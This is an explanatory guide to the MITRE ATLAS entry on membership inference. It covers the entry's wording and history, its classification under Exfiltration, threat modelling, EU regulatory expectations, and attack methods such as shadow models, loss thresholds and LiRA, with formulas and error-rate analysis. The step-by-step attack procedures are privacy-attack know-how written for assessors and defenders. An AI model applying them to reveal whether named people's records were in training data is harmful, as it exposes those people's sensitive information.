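# MITRE ATLAS AML.T0024.000, Infer Training Data Membership: what the entry says and how to apply it

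## What the ATLAS entry says and why it sits under Exfiltration

Membership inference is an attack on a machine-learning model that works out whether a particular record was in its training data. For example, a hospital might train a model only on patients with one disease, to predict how long each will need treatment, and let outside clinics query it. An insurer that gains access through one of those clinics could enter an applicant's age, weight and blood results, which it already holds, and study the model's answer, since models are often more confident about records from their training data than about new ones. If the insurer can tell from the answer that the applicant's record was in the training data, it learns that the applicant has the disease, which the record itself did not show. *Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, a University of British Columbia project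 page, also uses the example of patients with a rare disease, and says that merely revealing that someone belongs to such a group can be a severe privacy risk.

A record is a member if it is in the training data and a non-member otherwise. The attacker holds a record x and wants to know whether x ∈ D, where D is the training set. The answer is yes or no, so it carries at most one bit of information. MIT's course notes *Data Privacy and Security* give the same definition, which covers both models that anyone can download and models available only through an inference API, the interface through which a user sends inputs to a model and receives its outputs.

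MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, lists membership inference in ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), its public catalogue of attacks on AI. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer networks, and kept the vocabulary. A tactic is an attacker's aim, such as stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, and a sub-technique is a specific form of it. Membership inference is AML.T0024.000, the first sub-technique of AML.T0024, which is a technique under the tactic Exfiltration (AML.TA0010). Exfiltration is the fifteenth of 16 tactics, which are arranged roughly in the order of an attack, from Reconnaissance to Impact.

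### The entry in the July 2026 release

The record for AML.T0024.000 in release 2026.07 of the data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), is short. Its main fields and links are these:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Name | Infer Training Data Membership |
| Tactic | Exfiltration (AML.TA0010) |
| Parent technique | Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024) |
| Siblings | Invert AI Model (AML.T0024.001); Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) |
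| Platforms | Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI |
| Created | 13 May 2021 |
| Last modified | 27 May 2026 |
| Maturity | Feasible |
| References | None |

The first of the description's three sentences lists two possible aims for the attacker: to infer "the membership of a data sample" or to infer "global characteristics of the data" in the training set. Researchers call the second aim property inference, which means learning a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of records from one group. The entry's name covers only the first aim, membership inference, so someone who works from the matrix, where only names appear, will probably miss the second.

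MITRE gives two methods in the second sentence. Some attackers train a shadow model on data of known membership to learn how a model's output differs between members and non-members. MITRE adds that an attacker could obtain a shadow model through another ATLAS entry, Train Proxy via Replication, in which the attacker queries the target model many times and trains a copy on its answers. (Such a copy is useful as a shadow model only if the attacker keeps track of which records went into the copy's training.) The other method uses "statistics of model prediction scores", such as the model's confidence in its answer.

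According to the third sentence, the attack can make the model leak personally identifiable information ("PII of those in the training set") or intellectual property ("other forms of protected IP").

All three sentences omit how the attacker reaches the model, which an assessor needs to know. MITRE addresses this in the parent technique, which describes the theft of private information through the inference API. The parent points to a separate entry on API access, AML.T0040, where MITRE writes of "legitimate access to the inference API". So the attacker in this entry can be an ordinary customer. In the two sibling techniques, the attacker starts with the same access but obtains more, reconstructing training data from confidence scores in Invert AI Model and training a working copy of the model in Extract AI Model.

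In the platforms field, MITRE applies the entry to predictive models such as classifiers, generative models such as chatbots, and agents, but the description contains nothing specific to the last two. All three entries in the family have the same platforms. The field is not evidence that the attack works equally well on each platform.

The entry's reference list is empty. Most of the older entries also have no references, though the format allows them. Under Resource-Intensive Queries, which dates from March 2026, MITRE cites a research paper and an industry list of risks. People who write about AML.T0024.000 often connect it to Reza Shokri and colleagues, who introduced the shadow-model attack in 2017. The connection is very likely right, since "shadow model" is their term, but it is inferred from two words in the description, and an assessment should not present it as a citation by MITRE.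 According to *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024), a post from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton gathered resources to illustrate this sub-technique, but none of them appears in the entry.

The entry's modification date, 27 May 2026, doesn't help date the text, because many techniques in the file share it, which looks like the result of one bulk edit. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) also announced in May, in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, that MITRE now publishes ATLAS every month. Anyone who quotes the entry should therefore record the release number with the quotation and compare the text with the current file before relying on it.

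### How the wording developed

The entry predates its creation date in ATLAS. It began as an item in the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the forerunner of ATLAS, which Microsoft and MITRE released in October 2020 with contributions from 11 organisations including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) presented the matrix as a framework to help security analysts detect and respond to attacks on machine learning. In MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020), the item "Membership Inference Attack" is a single sentence stating that an adversary with access to an inference API may infer whether a data sample was in a training set. The item lists no methods or harms, but it includes the condition about API access, which MITRE later moved from the description to the parent technique.

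The placement has hardly changed since 2020. The 2020 item was listed under Exfiltration, in a group headed "Exfiltrate Training Data", with model inversion and model stealing. The same three attacks make up the family today. MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website in June 2021 with 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques. The entry's creation date, 13 May 2021, is a few weeks before that launch and about seven months after the 2020 matrix.

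A mirror of MITRE's repository preserves the website as MITRE built it on 31 March 2022. By then the description had three sentences, as it does now, including the shadow model, the prediction scores, the PII and the protected IP. MITRE must have added these details between October 2020 and March 2022. The only difference from the July 2026 text is that the 2022 text lacks the words "or global characteristics of the data".

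MITRE added those words after November 2024 and no later than July 2026. They are absent from CIRCL's *MITRE ATLAS Attack Pattern*, a copy that Luxembourg's computer incident response centre made in November 2024, and in September 2024 CTID also described the sub-technique only in terms of a sample's membership. The longer wording also appears in *Infer Training Data Membership*, a page in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of defences with a 2025 copyright line. MITRE may therefore have added the words in 2025, but the page does not give the ATLAS version it copies, so the range is hard to narrow with confidence.

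The date matters when reviewing old assessments. An assessor who tested only whether individual records could be identified as members would have covered the whole entry in 2023, but would miss one of its two aims today.

### Whether Exfiltration is the right tactic

MITRE has kept this attack under Exfiltration since 2020, but an obvious objection is that the hospital example matches almost nothing in MITRE's description of that tactic. In the file, MITRE describes it as techniques that adversaries use "to steal data from your network", typically by sending the data out over a command-and-control channel (the link an intruder uses to direct compromised machines) or an alternative channel. The insurer is outside the hospital's network, has no hidden channel, and makes only queries that the service permits. It holds the applicant's record before the attack begins, and it sends that record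 in rather than taking it out. It gains one new fact about the record, which it has to infer.

The other two sub-techniques, model inversion and model extraction, fit the Exfiltration tactic better than membership inference does. Someone who inverts a model gets data they did not have before, and someone who extracts a model gets a working copy of it.

Membership inference might instead fit under Discovery, which MITRE defines as gaining knowledge about the system. One Discovery technique, working out a model's family by sending it inputs and studying the responses, is mechanically very close to membership inference. ATLAS also allows a technique to have more than one tactic (AI Agent Tool Invocation has three), so MITRE could have listed Discovery alongside Exfiltration or in place of it, but it did not.

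One argument for the Exfiltration label is that confidential information leaves the system through the API, even though no file does. The hospital never meant to disclose who was in its training data, but after the attack the insurer knows this about one applicant. The argument is stronger if the insurer repeats the attack. With 10,000 applicants, it can query the model about each one and, as far as its guesses are right, list those in the hospital's data, which everyone would call exfiltration if it had copied the same list from a hospital server.

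In its instructions for the 2020 matrix, MITRE told readers to apply each tactic to the machine-learning subsystem, not to the whole corporate network. "Persistence", for instance, meant persistence in the ML subsystem. On that reading, the relevant boundary is the one around the model, and an answer from the inference API crosses it. The sentence about "your network" seems to be left over from ATT&CK, which is about networks.

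The definition of the tactic has moved in the same direction. In the March 2022 build, MITRE described the adversary's aim under Exfiltration as stealing "machine learning artifacts", a term that suggests models and datasets more than a yes-or-no fact about one record. The current definition adds "or other information about the AI system", which covers whether a record was in the training set. MITRE last modified the tactic on 9 April 2025, so the broader definition should be at least that old. For more than a year after the 2022 build, and possibly for three, the sub-technique may have been listed under a tactic whose definition did not really cover it.

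The Exfiltration label is defensible on balance, because ATLAS sorts techniques by the attacker's aim, and the aim here is usually to obtain something the owner keeps confidential. Discovery describes the mechanics better, but MITRE presents it as a stage at which attackers orient themselves "before deciding how to act", whereas the insurer's goal is the diagnosis itself. Discovery would fit better for an attacker who wants to know which dataset a company used in order to plan something else, but the current entry doesn't account for that attacker.

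Whether inferring membership counts as exfiltration depends largely on whether membership is confidential in the system under review. If a developer has published the full list of its training documents, a person who infers that one of them was used has taken nothing. An author who checks whether a company trained a model on her novel may run the same test as the insurer, and few people would call that theft, though the company might well regard the answer as a trade secret. The added aim of inferring global characteristics is slightly easier to classify as exfiltration, because the attacker need not start with a candidate record and learns something new, such as the share of patients from one clinic.

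The label is most misleading when a security team takes it literally and checks for the attack with its tools for ordinary data theft, which look for large or unusual transfers out of the network. The insurer's 10,000 conclusions come to 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, and the responses that carry them look like any other customer's. Any traces of the attack will be in the inference API's query logs. Theft of the training files themselves belongs to a different entry, Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025), and an attacker who has those files can look up the members instead of inferring them.

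## Setting the threat model: what the attacker wants, sees and knows

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, what access they have to the system and what they know beforehand. MITRE's entry leaves most of this open. It covers both an insurer who sees only a hospital model's top answer and a rival who has thousands of similar patient records and unlimited queries. The rival may well succeed on a model where the insurer fails. A report that a system "resists AML.T0024.000" is therefore of little use unless the assessor also states which attacker they tested.

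### Record membership as a guessing game

Researchers usually define the entry's first aim through a game between an attacker and a challenger, who trains the model. The version that most later work builds on comes from Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*:

1. The challenger draws n records at random from a population D. These are the training set S, and the challenger trains a model on them.
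2. The challenger flips a fair coin.
3. On heads, the challenger picks a record z at random from S. On tails, z comes from the whole population D.
4. The attacker receives z, access to the model, the number n and a description of D, and guesses how the coin fell.

The attacker's score is the membership advantage:

Advantage = 2 × Pr(correct guess) − 1 = TPR − FPR

Here the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags. An attack that flags 60% of members and 10% of non-members guesses right 75% of the time and has an advantage of 0.5, compared with 0 for random guessing.

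In step 3, z could by chance be a member even on tails, and some researchers prefer to exclude members from that draw. Yeom and colleagues keep them in, because otherwise an attacker could gain an advantage by knowing which records were likely to end up in S. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of such games, gives an extreme case. If one record makes up half of the population, it is almost certainly in the training set, and an attacker who answers "member" whenever it comes up gets an advantage of nearly 0.5 without looking at the model. Real tests can go wrong in a similar way. If all the members date from 2023 and all the non-members from 2025, an attack may only be detecting the difference in year.

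The assessor also has to decide how z is chosen. According to Salem and colleagues, drawing z at random measures the average risk, using a fixed list of records measures the risk to those people, and letting the attacker choose measures the worst-case risk, including the risk to outliers. The choice can reverse a finding, because an attack that is right only about half the time across the population may do much better against particular individuals.

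MITRE's phrase "a data sample" suggests a single record, but a patient with twelve visits may have contributed twelve records. The insurer wants to know whether the patient is in the data at all. Salem and colleagues call this user-level membership inference and connect it with privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, which protect people rather than individual records. User-level inference is also easier for the attacker, who can pool evidence from all twelve records, so a test on single records may understate the risk.

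### "Global characteristics" as a different attack

Property inference, the entry's second aim, needs its own game. Suri and Evans (2021) propose one in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*. A coin flip determines which of two versions of the population the trainer uses. The trainer draws a training set from that version and trains a model on it, and the attacker has to say which version it was. One of their examples is a spam filter that a company trains on its own email. In one version, 80% of the emails are negative in tone, and in the other, 50% are. An outsider who can tell which version is true shortly before the quarterly results may learn that the company is doing badly.

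This attacker has no candidate record and needs hypotheses worth testing, though Suri and Evans also show attacks that estimate a proportion directly. The attacker usually trains many models on datasets with and without the property, then trains a meta-classifier to tell the two groups of models apart. Ganju and colleagues gave their 2018 meta-classifier the target's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Lessons Learned* (2022), a paper on defences, explains that the neurons within a layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes, so two equivalent networks can have very different lists of weights. Ganju and colleagues dealt with this by treating each layer as an unordered set. Someone with only API access can't run their attack, but Suri and Evans found that attacks using only queries and little computation often did about as well as those needing far more computation.

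The defences differ too, so a good result on record membership is no evidence about property inference. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the distribution of trained models, which also limits the membership advantage. It does little to hide the tone of a company's email, because that tone depends on thousands of records and the method aims to keep such totals accurate. Deleting the sensitive attribute also fails to prevent property inference, since other attributes correlate with it. Suri and Evans concluded that property inference had no known defence, but *Distribution inference risks* (2022) has since proposed some, based on an analysis of where the leakage comes from.

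The second aim is also harder to define than record membership, because models are built to capture statistical patterns. A loan model, for example, is meant to reflect how often past borrowers defaulted. To test for this aim, an assessor needs the owner to say which facts about the whole dataset are confidential, which might include the racial make-up of the borrowers.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates the two aims in AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Membership inference is NISTAML.033 and property inference is NISTAML.034. Both are classed as privacy attacks, alongside data reconstruction (.032) and model extraction (.031). Mapping the current ATLAS entry to NIST's scheme therefore requires both .033 and .034, and a table that gives only .033 reflects the entry's older, shorter wording. NIST's division is better to test against because each class has one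 aim and one game.

### What "inference API" covers

Only the parent technique mentions the inference API. In another entry, on crafting deceptive inputs, MITRE ATLAS equates API access with "black-box" access, in which the attacker can't look inside the model. Salem and colleagues use the term the same way and give a cloud-hosted model with an inference API as their example.

Inference APIs still vary widely in what they return. If the hospital's model sorts patients into four lengths of treatment, one API might return a score for each, such as 0.91, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.01, while another might return only "under two weeks". Both are inference APIs, but only the first gives the attacker the "model prediction scores" in MITRE's description. Label-only attacks exist for the second kind, which matters when choosing mitigations. The API may also cap the number of queries, which the entry doesn't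 mention either.

A generative model's API may return text alone or text with token probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each word or piece of a word. Both are outputs of an inference API in the ordinary sense, so both fall within the entry. An attacker who can get probabilities for text of their own choosing can directly measure the probability the model assigns to a candidate training document. The attacker has less information if the API returns probabilities only for text the model generates, and less still if it returns only text. "Has API access" is therefore too vague for an assessment of a chatbot, because it doesn't specify which of these outputs the attacker can get.

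MITRE has a separate entry for access to a model's weights ("white-box" access), Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044), so on a strict reading an attack on downloaded weights falls outside AML.T0024.000. But someone with the weights can compute everything an API would return, with no query limit and no logs. Salem and colleagues point out that a model running on customers' devices gives malicious customers this access, and that stealing a model can turn a black-box attacker into a white-box one. They also note that successful membership inference has the same consequences however the attacker gained access. If the weights are public, it would be a mistake to test only the API because the parent technique's title mentions an API. The assessor can test with the weights, cite both entries and explain why.

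### What the attacker knows beforehand

In the game, the attacker holds the complete record, which Yeom and colleagues write as a pair of the features x and the correct answer y. Real attackers may have only part of it. The insurer, for example, may not know how long the treatment lasted, which is what the model predicts. It can then see how confident the model is but can't check whether the prediction is right, and some attacks require that check.

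Most attacks also assume that the attacker has data similar to the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) includes this assumption in its security game, which lets the attacker sample from the training distribution because many attacks need such samples to train shadow models. The assumption is easy to accept for photographs of everyday objects but strong for records of patients with a rare disease, where an assessor should say how the attacker would get them.

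Salem and colleagues describe grey-box attackers, whose access falls between black-box and white-box. These attackers know something about how the model was built, such as its architecture, some training settings or the public model the owner fine-tuned. This information may be easy to get, since companies often announce which public model they started from.

| Words in ATLAS | What they assume in academic terms | What the assessor must add |
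|---|---|---|
| "membership of a data sample" | Record-level game; attacker holds the record | Whole record or part; one record or all of a person's; who picks it |
| "global characteristics of the data" | Property inference; attacker has hypotheses, no record | Which facts are confidential |
| "via AI Inference API" (parent technique) | Black-box access | Scores, labels, text or token probabilities; query limit |
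| "shadow model" | Attacker has similar data | Source and amount of data; knowledge of architecture |
| "statistics of model prediction scores" | API returns scores | Whether the attacker knows the correct answer |

A usable threat model for the hospital might read as follows. The attacker is a customer of the service who wants to know whether any record of a named applicant was in the training data. They can send 10,000 queries a month and see a score for each length of treatment. They know the applicant's age, weight and blood results but not the length of treatment. They have 5,000 records of similar patients from another source, and they don't know the model's architecture. Another assessor could repeat a test based on this threat model or challenge its assumptions.

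### When membership does harm

A yes-or-no answer hurts someone only if belonging to the dataset is itself sensitive, as it is in the hospital example. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) ran experiments on hospital discharge records. They also treat membership in that data as sensitive, though it reveals a hospital stay and not a diagnosis. Yeom and colleagues see the clearest threat where membership separates cases from controls. If a model's training data includes both sick and healthy people, membership alone doesn't show which group a person is in. To judge whether membership is sensitive, an analyst can ask what a stranger would learn from the sentence "this person's record is in the dataset".

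MITRE's statement that the attack can make a model leak "PII of those in the training set" fits this case badly, since the insurer already has the applicant's details. The phrase better describes extraction, in which an attacker obtains training data they didn't already have, such as a phone number from a chatbot. MITRE's wording is partly defensible, because a named person's presence in a disease dataset is personal information about them. NIST also says that attackers can use membership inference as a building block for data extraction. But if an assessor writes "leaks PII" in a report, most readers will imagine names and addresses coming out of the model. "Reveals whether a named person's record was in the training data" is more accurate.

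"Other forms of protected IP" is harder to interpret, and MITRE doesn't explain it. For record membership, the most natural reading is probably the developer's choice of sources, which the developer may treat as a trade secret. The phrase makes more sense for global characteristics. Suri and Evans mention that a fraud-detection model might reveal a company's transaction volume, which a competitor could use without seeing any individual records.

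### What European regulators expect

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed these attacks in Opinion 28/2024. The opinion covers when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous and so falls outside the GDPR. EDPB (2024) rejects the view that such models are always anonymous, and accepts that membership inference may be possible "in realistic scenarios". For a model to be anonymous, the likelihood of extracting a person's data from it, or of obtaining that data through queries, must be insignificant for everyone in the training set, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

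The opinion refers to "any" person, which is a worst-case standard, so an average advantage close to zero doesn't meet it. The evaluation should consider direct access to the model as well as queries, which goes beyond MITRE's parent technique. Authorities may expect different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only employees can reach. The board lists membership inference among the attacks that tests could cover, but warns that passing is evidence only of resistance to the attacks tested. It also wants the controller (the organisation responsible for the data) to document the threat model, the results, and who ran the tests, when and how. If an authority can't confirm from this documentation that the measures worked, it may find that the controller has failed to meet its accountability duty.

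The board's draft Guidelines 02/2026 on anonymisation go further and give membership inference its own paragraph (EDPB, 2026). In the example there, someone can work out from a supposedly anonymous dataset that a man called Alex belongs to a rowing club. Another example shows how knowing that someone is in a dataset can help reveal their diagnosis. If a table lists diagnoses by sex, birth year and shortened postcode, anyone who knows those three facts about a person, and knows that the person is in the data, can learn the person's diagnosis.

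For inferences that are hard to trace, the draft suggests producing the data or model with and without the person's records and checking whether the inference still works. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) observes that a membership test makes this comparison, since it measures whether an attacker can tell the two versions apart. Conclusions about "the population at large" don't count against anonymity. By that logic, most property inference would fall outside the board's test, even if the owner wants the facts kept secret. The consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping and Blockchain*, and the text may still change.

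### The same test in other hands

Many of the people who run this test are on the model owner's side or have a legitimate complaint, though MITRE writes of "adversaries". *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes owners who attack their own models before deployment as part of a data protection impact assessment. The *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) also describes a role for membership inference in audits under the GDPR and the EU's AI Act.

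An internal auditor is in a much stronger position than the insurer. They have the weights and the list of members, and they can retrain a small model without a given record. This access makes it easier for an attack to succeed and lets them measure how often it is wrong. A failed attack is harder to interpret because, as Brännvall and colleagues point out, it may mean that the model is safe or that the test was too weak. They want regulators to require validated tests.

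An author who suspects that a company trained a model on her book is closer to the insurer's position, but she also has to convince a judge. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the test can't do this for large commercial models. She must show that the model's behaviour on her book would be very unlikely if the developer had not used it, so she needs to know the test's false-positive rate over models trained without the book. She can't train such models, because she doesn't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the computing if she did.

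The usual substitutes don't solve her problem. She could test the model on books published after its training data was collected, but newer books differ in topic and style, which could alone change its response. She could compare the published text with her unpublished drafts, but publication also changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and might equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that had never been trained on the novels would still predict "Harry Potter" more readily, because the name appears in reviews, on fan sites and on Wikipedia.

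They offer ways around the problem. A publisher can hide a canary, a string chosen at random from a known set, in an article's web page. Later it ranks all the strings in the set by how strongly the model's output suggests that it trained on each one. If the model never trained on the canary, the chance that the canary ranks in the top k of N strings is at most k/N, because it was chosen at random and at most k strings can hold those places. With 1,000 strings, treating a place in the top ten as evidence of training gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%. Watermarks, which subtly skew the choice of words in a text, rest on similar reasoning. Both methods must be applied before publication, so they can't help an author whose book is already out. Her remaining option is to get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word, but a model may well have trained on a book without being able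 to do that.

If nobody can bound a membership test's false-positive rate, nobody can say how strong the evidence from a positive result is, even if the author only wants a hint. The test could still help her decide whether to pursue a claim, or support a request to see the developer's records, which would settle the matter directly. This problem seems to apply to large models with secret training data, and much less to an auditor who can retrain the model and count the test's errors. The insurer has the same uncertainty as the author but doesn't have to convince anyone, and it may turn an applicant away on a wrong guess.

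## Running the test: shadow models, score statistics and error rates

The insurer's error rate depends on the attack it runs and on how much evidence it requires before it treats an applicant as a member. The strongest attacks now combine shadow models and score statistics, which MITRE describes as alternative methods.

### Training shadow models

An attacker with only an inference API has no examples of known members to learn from. Shokri and colleagues got around this by training models of their own, whose members they did know. Their attack has five steps:

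1. Obtain records similar to the target's training data.
2. Train several shadow models on different parts of these records, each time holding back an equal number. Use the target's architecture and training method, or the same cloud service.
3. Query each shadow model with the records it trained on and label its outputs "in". Query it with the held-back records and label those outputs "out".
4. Train an attack classifier to tell "in" outputs from "out" outputs. Train a separate one for each class that the target predicts, because typical scores differ between classes.
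5. Query the target with the candidate record and give its scores to the attack classifier for the record's true class, which returns a probability of membership.

The insurer could carry out the first four steps with its 5,000 records of similar patients. The fifth step requires the applicant's true length of treatment, which the insurer doesn't know. It could use the model's top prediction instead, but this would probably cause more errors.

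Shokri and colleagues tried the attack on shopping histories, location check-ins, Texas hospital stays, census records and two kinds of image. Many of the targets were classifiers they had trained through Google Prediction API and Amazon ML, cloud services that hid the type of model from customers. They tested equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would give a precision (the share of flagged records that are members) of 50%. The results below are for the Google models.

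| Data | Classes | Shadow models | Target's accuracy on training data | Target's accuracy on new data | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 2 | 20 | 85% | 84% | 50% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 50 | 98% | 93% | 52% |
| Locations | 30 | 60 | 100% | 67% | 68% |
| Hospital stays | 100 | 10 | 67% | 52% | 66% |
| Purchases | 100 | 20 | 100% | 66% | 94% |

The attack did best on overfitted models, which were much more accurate on their training data than on new data. Its precision also depended on the number of classes, falling from 94% to 51% when Shokri and colleagues sorted the same purchases into two classes instead of 100.

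Overfitting doesn't fully explain the attack's success. One of the Amazon purchase models had 100% training accuracy and 50% test accuracy, a wider gap than the Google model's 100% and 66%. Yet the attack's median precision across classes was 84% on the Amazon model and 94% on the Google model. Shokri and colleagues concluded that the type of model matters too. Their figures come from small classifiers on the cloud services of 2016, so they help explain the attack but are of little use for estimating the risk to a current system.

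### Whether replication produces a shadow model

MITRE writes that an attacker could obtain a shadow model through Train Proxy via Replication (AML.T0005.001), which involves training a copy of the target model from its outputs.

This is a poor match for the attack above. A replica imitates the target's answers, whereas Shokri and colleagues wanted models that respond to their own training data as the target responds to its own. To build those, the attacker needs similar data, a similar training method and a list of which records went into each model, none of which the target's answers provide. An attacker who trains a replica on their own records knows which records they used, but the replica has learned the target's answers instead of the true ones, so it may not respond to those records as the target responds to its own training data.

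Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts (AML.T0005.000) usually fits shadow models better than the replication entry does. It covers proxies that an attacker trains from representative "data, model architectures, and pre-trained models". The choice of entry affects what a defender looks for, because replication leaves many queries in the API logs. But an attacker who already has similar data can train every shadow model without querying the target, and then query it just once per candidate.

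Two published attacks come closer to MITRE's wording. One is a variant that Shokri and colleagues devised for attackers who have no data similar to the target's training data. The attacker starts with a random record, queries the target, changes some of the record's features and keeps the changes that raise the target's confidence in a chosen class. Once the confidence is high enough, the record can be used to train the shadow models. With 30,000 synthetic purchase records and eight shadow models, precision was 90%, compared with 94% for real data, but the share of members the attack found fell from 99% to 53%. On a few classes that were rare in the target's training data, precision was below 10%.

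Each synthetic record took an average of 156 queries, so the whole set took about 4.7 million. Under the hospital's cap of 10,000 queries a month, that would take 39 years. The method also finds plausible records by trial and error, which Shokri and colleagues expected to fail for high-resolution images.

The transfer attack in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (Li and Zhang, 2020) fits the replication entry fully. It is designed for APIs that return only a label. The attacker sends their own records to the target, replaces the true labels with the target's answers and trains a local copy on the result. They then run the candidate through the copy and flag it as a member if the copy predicts the candidate's true label confidently enough. The copy was trained on neither the target's members nor the non-members under test, but its outputs still differed between the two groups because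 it had reproduced some of the target's behaviour on its members.

Li and Zhang measured success by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Against their most overfitted CIFAR-10 model (CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes), the transfer attack scored 0.94, while flagging every record the target classified correctly scored 0.815. On two of their four datasets, the transfer attack did only about as well as that simple rule. They didn't report how many members the attack finds at a low false-positive rate. The results therefore show that label-only APIs leak membership on average, but not whether an attacker could trust any single answer.

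### A threshold on the loss

The simplest attack on prediction scores needs no shadow models. Yeom and colleagues proposed using the model's loss. For a classifier, this is usually −log p, where p is the score the model gives to the correct answer. A score of 0.91 gives a loss of 0.09, and a score of 0.30 gives a loss of 1.20. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so the attacker flags a record as a member if its loss is below a threshold.

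This attack also requires the correct answer. An attacker without it can instead use the model's highest score or how evenly the scores are spread. Li and Zhang compared these substitutes with the loss in their own attack, and the loss worked best.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested the threshold attack against a CIFAR-10 model with 92% accuracy on new images. The attack's balanced accuracy, which is its accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members, was 60%. On the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should be surest that it has found members, it was right only 48% of the time. On the 1% with the highest loss, which it labeled non-members, it was always right.

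This is because some images are easy to classify. A clear photograph of a lorry has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, so a low loss is weak evidence of membership. A high loss is much better evidence that the model never saw the image. The threshold attack can therefore rule people out of a dataset, but the insurer wants to place people in it, and the attack can hardly ever do that with confidence.

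### Why the false-positive rate matters most

Suppose that the insurer tests 10,000 applicants, of whom 100 are in the hospital's data. It can choose between two attacks.

| | TPR | FPR | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 60% | 10% | 60 | 990 | about 6% | 75% |
| Attack B | 10% | 0.1% | 10 | about 10 | about 50% | about 55% |

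Attack A has much higher balanced accuracy, but about 94% of the people it flags were never in the data. Attack B misses 90 of the 100 members, but about half of the people it flags are members, which could well be enough for an insurer to act on. Ranking the two attacks by balanced accuracy alone would therefore put them in the wrong order for this purpose.

If π is the share of candidates who are members, the general formula is:

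Precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Attack A's precision would be 86% with equal numbers of members and non-members, as in most published tests. Shokri and colleagues' best result needs the same correction. Their attack reached 93.5% precision on a balanced test and flagged nearly every member, which implies a false-positive rate of about 7%. If only 1% of the candidates were members, its precision would drop to about 13%.

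For these reasons, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. They prefer this to precision because the share of members among the people an attacker might test is often unknown. An assessor who can estimate that share should also report precision, so that readers can judge how far to trust a positive result.

Measuring a low false-positive rate takes a lot of data. With 1,000 known non-members, a single wrong flag moves the measured rate from 0% to 0.1%, so an assessor who wants to verify a rate near 0.1% needs at least about 10,000 non-members. The stricter rate of 0.001%, which many papers also report, permits no wrong flags in a test with 25,000 non-members. A hospital that holds only a few thousand records can't measure false-positive rates that low from a single model.

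### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues designed LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, to account for differences between easy and hard records. It compares the target model's score on a record with the scores that the same record gets from models that did and did not train on it, rather than applying one threshold to all records.

1. Train many shadow models on random samples of similar data, so that half of them include the candidate and half don't. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 for most of their experiments.
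2. Record the score p that each shadow model gives to the candidate's correct answer, and convert it to log-odds: φ = log(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds follow a bell curve fairly closely, whereas raw scores and losses don't.
3. Fit one bell curve to the log-odds from the models that included the candidate, with mean μ_in and variance σ²_in, and another to the rest, with mean μ_out and variance σ²_out.
4. Query the target, convert its score to log-odds φ_obs, and divide the heights of the two curves at that point:

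Λ = N(φ_obs; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ_obs; μ_out, σ²_out)

The attacker flags the record as a member if Λ exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test finds more members at a given false-positive rate than one based on the true likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it uses one score instead of the whole model and assumes that scores follow bell curves.

Suppose an applicant has an unusual combination of blood results. Shadow models that trained on her record average log-odds of 4 on it, and the others average 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the target's log-odds are 3.5, a score of 97%, Λ is about 20. For a typical patient, the averages might be 4 and 3.9, because models predict his result well without training on his record. The same score of 97% then gives a Λ of about 0.96, which is almost no evidence either way. A loss threshold would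 treat the two patients identically because their scores are the same.

If 1% of applicants are in the data, the odds that the unusual applicant is a member are 1 to 99 before the test. A ratio of 20 raises those odds to roughly 1 to 5, or a probability of 17%. The insurer would need a ratio above 99 for membership to be more likely than not.

Carlini and colleagues compared the attacks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

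| Attack | CIFAR-10: balanced accuracy | CIFAR-10: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100: balanced accuracy | CIFAR-100: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues' shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

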